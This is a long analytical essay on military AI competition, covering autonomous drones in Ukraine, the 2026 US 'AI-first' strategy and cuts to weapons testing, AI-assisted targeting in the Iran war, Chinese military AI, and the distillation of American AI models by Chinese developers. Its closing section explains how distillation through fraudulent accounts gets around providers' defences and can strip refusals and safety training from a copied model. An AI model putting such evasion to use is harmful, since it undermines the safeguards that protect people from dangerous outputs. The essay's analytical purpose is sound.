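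Russia introduced automatic tracking on its Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said his country would soon have an equivalent, and in March Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision. Ukraine was three to nine months behind, depending on when in 2023 the Lancet's feature appeared.

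But the Lancet's tracking did not yet work well. Combat footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In February, the month of Fedorov's announcement, Western experts were asking whether the drone could recognise objects reliably. Ukraine was promising to match a capability that Russia had put into service before it was dependable. Ukraine had good reason to want tracking anyway, since jamming was defeating its drones, so the Lancet may have influenced when Ukraine pursued tracking more than whether it did.

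Both sides could demonstrate self-guiding drones long before they had reliable ones. Ukraine's version had similar trouble, and in the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. Russia first presented its next tracking drone, the Tyuvik, in June 2024 and began mass-producing it in May 2025.

In the next exchange, Russia adopted a technology that Ukraine had tried first, and did better with it. Ukraine began experimenting in 2022 with drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Ukraine struggled to make these drones in quantity. Kostiuk and colleagues say the Russians saw the technology and increased production from November 2024. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the drones caused serious problems for Ukrainian troops from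 mid-2024, so the Russians probably had a useful number before mass production began. By June 2025 Ukraine was trying to catch up.

Fibre-optic drones are evidence that rivals do not always rush towards more automation. They are heavier, slower and harder to control than ordinary drones, but a person steers them through a cable all the way to the target. Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades. Both sides chose this older, more dependable technology partly because automatic tracking was not good enough, even though their enemy was racing to automate. The Russian copy does not seem to have been less reliable than the original, perhaps because the design was so simple that copying it required little hidden knowledge.

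There is less evidence of copying in software that selects targets. The reported Ukrainian test of 2024 came before the V2U, but no public evidence connects the two. Similar parts are weak evidence of copying, because anyone can buy them. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, in several Russian weapons. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian firms build on vision software that anyone can download.

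CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Ukrainian manufacturers have an interest in saying this because they sell encrypted software. Russia has not always encrypted its own. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators who opened one of Russia's newer drones could read the code that determined what it looked for. Capturing such a drone could help Ukraine design better decoys and drones.

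### How often automatic guidance works

The most often quoted figures, from CSIS, are that about 10 to 20 per cent of drone attacks succeed without automatic guidance and about 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. But they are estimates from interviews, and some of the interviewees make or sell the equipment. No one has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

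The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. According to the same study, highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help, so for them guidance might only double the rate. A "success" can also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target, so a drone may count as successful if it reaches a tank without hitting the weak spot needed to destroy it.

It is also unclear which attacks the quoted success rates include. If 75 per cent of drones hit once they have locked on, but only half get close enough to lock on, about 38 per cent of launches succeed. A Ukrainian developer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years told reporters in May 2025 that it was difficult to get small drones within range of a Russian target. CSIS also says that guidance cuts the number of drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two. That is roughly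 the reduction anyone would calculate from the quoted success rates, so it may not be separate evidence.

Users and manufacturers disagree most about moving targets. The maker of the VGI-9, a popular Ukrainian system, says it can hit vehicles travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, and another company says its software locks on from a kilometre away. The developer quoted in May 2025 said that drones still had trouble homing in on moving targets and that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, whose unit had tried automatic targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against a vehicle on rough ground. The software has probably improved since then, but neither army has released figures showing by how much.

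Fog, rain, snow and darkness make it harder for a camera to find a target. Decoys and camouflage can fool both software and people. CSIS says that trained software can recognise some decoys and camouflage, but that developers must keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. A model that can identify one inflatable tank as a decoy may fail on a newer version. Published footage is little help in judging how well the software handles such deception, because armies choose what to release. The Lancet videos that the Institute for the Study of War reviewed showed hits on some artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed the drone pursuing a camouflaged target.

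Harm to friendly troops is even harder to measure. Ukrainian operators use a shared planning system partly to avoid hitting their own side, so the risk is evidently real, but neither army has published a count of such accidents. There is no reliable count of civilians killed by self-guiding drones either. One Ukrainian system can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which could help an operator avoid civilian vehicles. But if the software selects targets without an operator, recognising a minivan does not establish whether it is carrying soldiers or civilians.

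### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

The evidence that software chose the final target is good but incomplete. The drone flew in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Inside the drone, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer with stored pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target its software was trained to recognise. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian crimes. *New York Times* reporters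 photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal strike.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it arrived. So the known fault was in steering, and the software did not mistake a person for a tank. Better software would not have protected the people there, because a drone that worked would have hit fuel tanks at a civilian site and might have killed more people. The Russians who chose the petrol station as a target bear the responsibility.

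Automation still added dangers. The drone had no antenna, so it could not receive an order to turn back. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) had warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that ordinary drone detectors might miss these weapons, leaving residents less time to take cover. Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode, which may have limited the harm.

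Russia has not said what trials it carried out beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell which tests it skipped. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in operational use over the inhabited city of Zaporizhzhia since May.

### Can combat replace testing?

Many Ukrainian soldiers and engineers would disagree that they are skipping tests. Kostiuk and colleagues describe engineers, soldiers and repair crews exchanging reports directly and changing designs as they learn. They warn that lessons about drones and jamming can go out of date within weeks. A drone that passed a two-year trial would have been tested against jammers the enemy no longer used.

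Peacetime testing can also measure the wrong thing. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected enemies did little jamming. The drone performed badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff then visited the country more than 30 times, and what they learned helped them build a replacement that could resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation.

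An army that waited a year for more certain evidence would also lose soldiers whom an imperfect system might have saved. If one attack in eight succeeds, a crew must launch eight drones on average to stop one vehicle, and may give away its position each time. Even at the cautious figure of 38 per cent success, it would need fewer than three. When tracking fails after a pilot has picked out a tank in a field, the usual result is a wasted drone, so in this setting a system that performs better is mostly also safer.

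This is a strong argument for automatic tracking near the front. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a zone 20 to 30 kilometres deep where drones detect and attack anything that moves, and few civilians can live there. The argument is much weaker for software that selects targets in a city, where the people harmed by a mistake have no part in the decision and no way to report the fault.

Combat leaves poor records of failure. An attack drone destroys itself and its data when it works. Jamming may cut the video just as the software takes over, so the crew can't tell from the video whether the drone hit or missed. Reconnaissance drones can film some of the results near the front, but their footage doesn't show why an attack drone's computer lost the target. Crews and manufacturers also have more reason to report successes than failures. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, the Ukrainians who examined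 the wreckage probably learned more about the drone's faults than its designers did.

Better records would be valuable because this war produces far more trials than any peacetime army could run. Ukraine builds enough drones in a week for the 30,000 or so trials needed to show that a system rarely fails. Ukraine would still have to record what each drone attacked, what it hit and which version of the software it carried. Hit rates alone would not be enough, because they don't count harm to bystanders.

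Some developers have combined range tests with combat. In 2024 the American firm Shield AI brought its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to a Ukrainian test range, where it faced seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, with company engineers on hand. It found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. Because the V-BAT returns from its missions, its engineers can study a flight afterwards in a way that the makers of an exploding drone cannot. The whole programme took only a few months during the war, which suggests that an army in a hurry can still test a drone on a range before using it in combat.

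Other armies are already studying these weapons and may buy them for wars in which their faults would be harder to tolerate. One Ukrainian company makes a guidance module for $50 to $100 that fits most common FPV drones, and dozens of manufacturers use it. Ukrainian firms train their software on small sets of images and retrain it often as Russian equipment and camouflage change. A foreign buyer might use the module among different vehicles, in towns full of people, with no engineers nearby to correct the software each week. Its soldiers may also leave the weapon unused if they don't trust it. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, drew partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and concluded that the Pentagon should modernise its testing but not eliminate it.

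## American and Chinese military AI since 2023

The United States began planning for mass-produced drones in the second year of the war in Ukraine. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous aircraft, boats and other vehicles within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. American companies had better AI, but Chinese factories made most of the world's small drones.

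### Replicator and its trials

By the end of the two years, the armed forces had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some models had proved unreliable, that others cost too much or took too long to build, and that the Pentagon had struggled to find software to control many drones from different makers. The Pentagon passed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which it later requested $54.6 billion.

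During US Navy trials off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error. The Wall Street Journal later described an exercise in which more than a dozen of about 30 boats running software from the defence company Anduril stopped responding to commands. They idled as a safety measure, but they drifted and endangered other vessels, and sailors warned that people could die. Anduril replied that companies find and fix such failures by testing.

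These failures happened in trials, where crews could rescue the captain and engineers could examine the boats, so they are evidence that a race does not always remove testing. But under Hicks's timetable, the Navy should have been receiving reliable boats in large numbers by then.

### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War), ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future (Department of War, 2026). He set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop ways to fight with drone swarms, one to build software agents that help plan and carry out attacks, and one to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

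The strategy's best-known rule requires suppliers to be able to deliver new models quickly, but it does not require the armed forces to switch to every one. Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Commentators usually describe the rule as an order to adopt new models within 30 days, and officials whose superiors measure deployment speed have an obvious reason to treat the limit as a target.

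Thirty days limits what testers can learn, because showing that a system rarely fails takes about 30,000 trials, or 1,000 a day. A computer can easily put that many questions to a language model, but someone has to check the answers, and an operational test also takes up real users' time. If the supplier releases another model a month later, testers have to repeat much of this work.

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the under secretary for research and engineering, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires for the largest weapons programmes before full production, but it can waive the Pentagon's own rules, which matter more for smaller programmes and software updates. Tsotniashvili,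 a specialist quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress. I know of no public list of the waivers the board has granted.

This strategy is the source of the sentence Arbel and Tokson quote, in which Hegseth ranks the risks of moving slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". His judgement may be right for a program that summarises supply records and wrong for one that recommends targets, where a mistake can do far more harm. The public text doesn't distinguish between such programs. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, cycle time, use and effect on missions, but none of how often a system is wrong. A manager's monthly report would therefore show how long a test delayed deployment, but might not show that the test prevented an accident.

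Hegseth also wrote that the United States was already ahead. In Armstrong's model with full information, a leader with a comfortable gap can be careful without losing the lead. But Hegseth expected no point at which the lead would be safe, so he thought the country should keep extending it. He told senators in the spring that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

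### The June memorandum and the dispute with Anthropic

President Trump set a similar policy for both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. But Trump's memorandum puts more emphasis on testing than Hegseth's strategy did.

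| Subject | January strategy | June memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial models | Suppliers should make deployment possible within 30 days of release | Agencies must revise their purchasing within 120 days to bring in models faster, with no time limit for each model |
| Testing | Among the areas where "blockers" must go | Required, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Suppliers' restrictions | Contracts must allow "any lawful use" | No company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on |
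| Autonomous weapons | No new rule in the public text | The Pentagon must update its directive within 90 days and review it every year |

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the memorandum orders deployment within a month and does not identify an office responsible for making the systems reliable. The one-month figure comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum, and Trump did tell the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to produce the test methods. The broader criticism still holds, because he did not say who would carry out the tests, and a planned AI test range depends on Congress funding it.

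Trump justified the hurry partly by saying that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The public text gives no examples.

The rules on suppliers bear on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic objected to removing safeguards that prevented its models from being used for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the administration moved to cut off federal work with it, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry report that it did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match. With more suppliers, the Pentagon can drop a faulty model more easily, but it also has more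 models to test. Anthropic's restrictions were a limit that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive, though a government has good reason not to let a private company withdraw a tool in the middle of a war.

### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. His order reduced its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended the support of about 80 contractors. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

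On those figures, the office lost about half its own staff, and about three-quarters of its workforce including contractors. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, say its resources were cut by 80 per cent. They were the office's last two directors before the cut, so they know the work well but also have reason to defend it.

The smaller office still oversees tests of the largest programmes, as the law requires. Each armed service has its own operational test agency, which can find faults but belongs to an organisation that wants the weapons. The Chief Digital and AI Office helps to evaluate AI. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board and receives the monthly reports on speed. One official is therefore responsible for deploying AI quickly, for much of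 its evaluation and for waiving the rules.

Hegseth's seven projects were due to give users their first demonstrations within six months, by early July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Whatever caused the delay, a smaller test office and a board for removing obstacles did not prevent it.

### Choosing targets in Iran

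American forces used AI on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the American unit best placed to attack a target and suggested a weapon and an angle of attack. Language models such as Claude scanned and summarised documents for the system.

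Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Just Security quotes a sworn Pentagon statement that a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, contributed to attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that the number of users had risen fourfold and daily AI data use eightfold. He also reported that targeting was coordinated faster (Stanley, 2026). All these figures measure activity, and none shows how many of the targets were wrong.

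*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts choose fixed sites in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and Central Command has built up its list of them over decades. A count of 1,000 targets generated in a day therefore doesn't mean that AI discovered that many. In many cases, "generating" a target may have meant retrieving an old entry and matching it to a weapon.

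People were supposed to check each fixed target more than once. Military lawyers reviewed the list, and other reviewers looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident a human was in the loop, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. In the same article, Senator Mark Kelly pointed out that Congress has set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is less definite than requiring a person to approve every shot.

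A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. At that rate, seven people working around the clock could give each target ten minutes, so the pace alone doesn't prove that approval was a formality. The evidence the reviewers saw matters more. Someone who checks a recommendation only against the database it came from will probably repeat the database's mistakes. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

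### The strike on the Minab school

In the opening hours of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, near a Revolutionary Guard naval complex. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (AP, 2026) reports that the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians.

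The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published it by mid-July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from leaks, which consistently point to old intelligence. A source told The Washington Post (2026) in March that the first findings pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the coordinates relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. More recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even a list of Iranian businesses included the school.

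An analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources later made a more serious allegation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts about it.

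None of this establishes that AI chose the school. Albergotti's sources blamed people, though they spoke in March, before much of the other evidence appeared. If CNN's sources are right, a warning built into the software worked and people overrode it. AI could still have contributed by moving the site up the list or by speeding up the campaign and leaving reviewers less time, but nobody has published evidence of either. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reasonably asks investigators to examine what part AI may have played at each stage.

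The missing check was a fresh look at the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) considers the use of old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Minab is weak evidence about race dynamics, because the haste came from the war itself and not from any prospect of Iran overtaking the United States in targeting software. It does suggest an operational test for any system like Maven, in which testers add out-of-date sites to a target list, run the system at wartime speed, and count how many of those sites the reviewers approve. I know of no public record of such a test. Nothing limited the harm at the school, and the secrecy of the Pentagon's inquiry makes it harder for other armed forces to learn from what happened.

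### What China buys and fields

China began planning for military AI well before Replicator. Its 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has since made "intelligentised" warfare a long-term goal. For PLA planners, this means using AI throughout the force, from sensors and weapons to commanders' decisions.

Purchasing records are outsiders' best source on this work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and their institutes remained important, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won two or more contracts were companies with no reported state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. China is therefore drawing on young technology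 firms, as the Pentagon is. The records leave out secret contracts, and an award does not show that the product worked.

Beijing displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and armed ground robots at its military parade in September 2025. Officials said the weapons were in service. Even if they were, observers could learn little about their software from a parade, and could not tell whether a vehicle carried on a truck was able to drive itself. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record comparable to Maven's in Iran or the Lancet's in Ukraine.

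The PLA also uses commercial models, some of them American. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA, including some at its Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and there was no sign that troops were using it. Meta said its terms forbade military use.

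Chinese models have since become good enough to replace American ones. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms company Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could reportedly drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour in support of troops. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That comparison measures the system's speed, not the quality of its assessments. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built.

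Chinese regulations that took effect in February 2022 require performance tests, then operational tests, then checks on equipment in service, much like the three stages used in the United States. But the PLA does not publish the results, and it has no equivalent of the American auditors and test directors who criticise weapons in public. Xi Jinping has also removed many senior officers for corruption since 2023, including a defence minister who had previously run the department that buys weapons. These removals are a reason to doubt whether the PLA always reported test results honestly, but I know of no documented case of dishonest reporting involving an AI system.

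### Chinese officers' doubts

Chinese military writers openly discuss reliability problems that the parades do not show. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed 64 articles that Chinese officers, defence researchers and other specialists published between 2017 and 2022. These writers worried that the PLA lacked good military data because it had little combat experience, and that its sensors and communications could not supply AI with reliable information in a war. Some doubted that its testing methods and technical standards were adequate. Others feared that an enemy could deceive the systems, or that commanders would not understand the reasons for a system's recommendations.

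An article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, warned in July 2025 that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for more research into the ethical and legal problems. The Chinese officers Scharre has met were similarly sceptical about AI.

American officials and critics voice many of the same worries, which makes it hard to believe that Chinese officers don't care about human oversight. But their articles are not evidence of what the PLA does. An officer who complains about poor data may want a larger data budget, and most of the articles Bresnick reviewed were written before today's language models. The officers' doubts also might not delay a system that a leader in Beijing ordered into service.

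### Copying, planning or holding back

Some of China's ideas came from the United States. Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that the PLA's early thinking about AI drew on close study of American programmes. Chinese specialists still follow American policy closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of Trump's June memorandum, appeared 19 days after he signed it. ChatBIT reused an American model directly. Some American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs.

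Studying a rival's programme does not mean copying it, however. China's goal of intelligentised warfare predates Replicator, and its strength in cheap drones grew out of its own civilian industry. Hicks was reacting to that strength. Steckler points out that the United States still depends on China's civilian industry because drone manufacturers lack alternatives to Chinese components.

There is less evidence that China is deliberately holding back. The Communist Party has a strong interest in keeping commanders and machines under central control, which may delay the most autonomous weapons. But the PLA continues to buy AI in large quantities. China seems to me to be following its own long-term plan and borrowing American ideas and models where they help.

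Whether China tests its military AI less than the United States does is hard to tell. Outsiders can count the Pentagon's testers and read about boats colliding off California, but they have almost no comparable information about the PLA. An American official who assumes that China skimps on testing may be right, but can't prove it from the public record.

### Is slow adoption the greater danger?

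Steckler's study of eight obstacles to military AI makes a careful case for moving faster. It argues that decades of American superiority have left the armed forces with slow procedures, cautious habits and a weak industrial base. A war with China would remove some of these obstacles, but new factories, training and supply lines would take time and might come too late. Steckler wants the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk now, and to drop failing products quickly.

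Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, thinks some uses of AI are wrong however slowly they are introduced. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that commercial language models are a security risk in surveillance and targeting. The models' training data include personal information that an enemy might extract, and text from the open internet that an enemy could have planted. Khlaaf has also argued that safety engineers can assess a system only for a defined task in defined conditions, and a general-purpose model has neither. A month of testing would not solve that problem, and a year might not either.

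Kane and Chaudhry support part of this case with figures from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark. Leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, they invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones that search supplied documents may do much better. The results are a poor guide to Maven's error rate, but they show why the Pentagon needs to measure that rate for each task.

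Schmidt and Guertin also want faster adoption but reject the idea that testing prevents it. They expect commanders to avoid a weapon if they don't know its limits, so skipping a test may delay real use even if the weapon arrives sooner. They also fear that a good demonstration could persuade commanders to trust a system with a hidden flaw. They propose adding small updates continuously and letting front-line units try them, as long as every change is reversible. They would use AI to generate and run tests but would not let an algorithm certify a weapon without human judgement.

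Steckler largely agrees with them on this point. He warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption and endanger soldiers, and he recommends investing in better test facilities. They disagree more sharply with Hegseth, who treats testing as one obstacle among many, and with Khlaaf, who would keep commercial models out of targeting altogether.

Replicator's shortfall partly supports Schmidt and Guertin, because its reported causes were unreliable products, high prices, slow production and poor software, not too much operational testing. But commanders used Maven heavily in the strikes on Iran even though its error rate was not public, so a lack of published test results does not always discourage them. They may have seen secret results, or the pressure of war may have mattered more than their doubts. Steckler notes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale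 of the strikes but did not bring strategic success.

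## Copying and shortened testing among makers of general AI models

The American and Chinese armed forces both adapt commercial models made by companies that are also racing each other. American companies are ahead, and since early 2025 they have accused Chinese rivals of catching up by copying. Chinese models have also done worse in most American safety tests, as one would expect if their makers were rushing to catch up. But the leading American companies have also shortened tests and weakened their safety promises, often when their closest rival was another American company.

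### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

The copier first writes thousands of prompts in a field it cares about, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher, saves the replies and throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to predict each saved reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by reducing a quantity called the loss:

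*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the next token in the teacher's reply, and *p* is the probability the student assigned to that token. A token assigned a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 90 per cent adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its replies resemble the teacher's.

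A developer copying another company's model can collect more than its answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model for good answers during training, even on problems the copied model never solved.

Distillation is cheap, but some popular figures exaggerate the saving. In a $600 experiment in 2023, a Stanford team trained Meta's Llama further on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) contrasts that $600 with the $82,000 cost of training Llama, which it mistakenly describes as the teacher. Llama was the student, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000.

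The formula also shows why safety training may not carry over to the student. The loss counts only the prompts the copier chose, so if they are all about software, the student gets no reward for refusing to help make a nerve agent. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can weaken refusals a model already had, even when the training examples are harmless. A copier could include the teacher's refusals in the training data, or replace them with its own. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

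The teacher's maker may also run separate programs that block dangerous exchanges and employ staff who close suspicious accounts. These protections are outside the teacher, so the saved replies don't contain them. The teacher's test results also don't apply to the student, which has different weights and may fail in different places. The copier is in the same position as the Tesmari engineers who had recordings of the radar but no log of its mistakes.

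### The accusations

The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since named more companies and reported much larger numbers. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) collects these later claims.

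| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

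Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers gained access through resellers who run large networks of accounts. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

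This is detailed evidence that someone was harvesting replies, but Anthropic did not publish the records, and it has an interest in the result. It used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its totals have also changed. In June it told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Its September total for May to July is five times as large, either because traffic jumped in July or because Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

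The US government has gone further than the companies. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers and said distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy (CyberScoop). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

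The number of exchanges cannot show how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek has said that it used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could noticeably improve particular skills. But they could not have taught a model language and general knowledge, which R1's base model learned from training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### The replies

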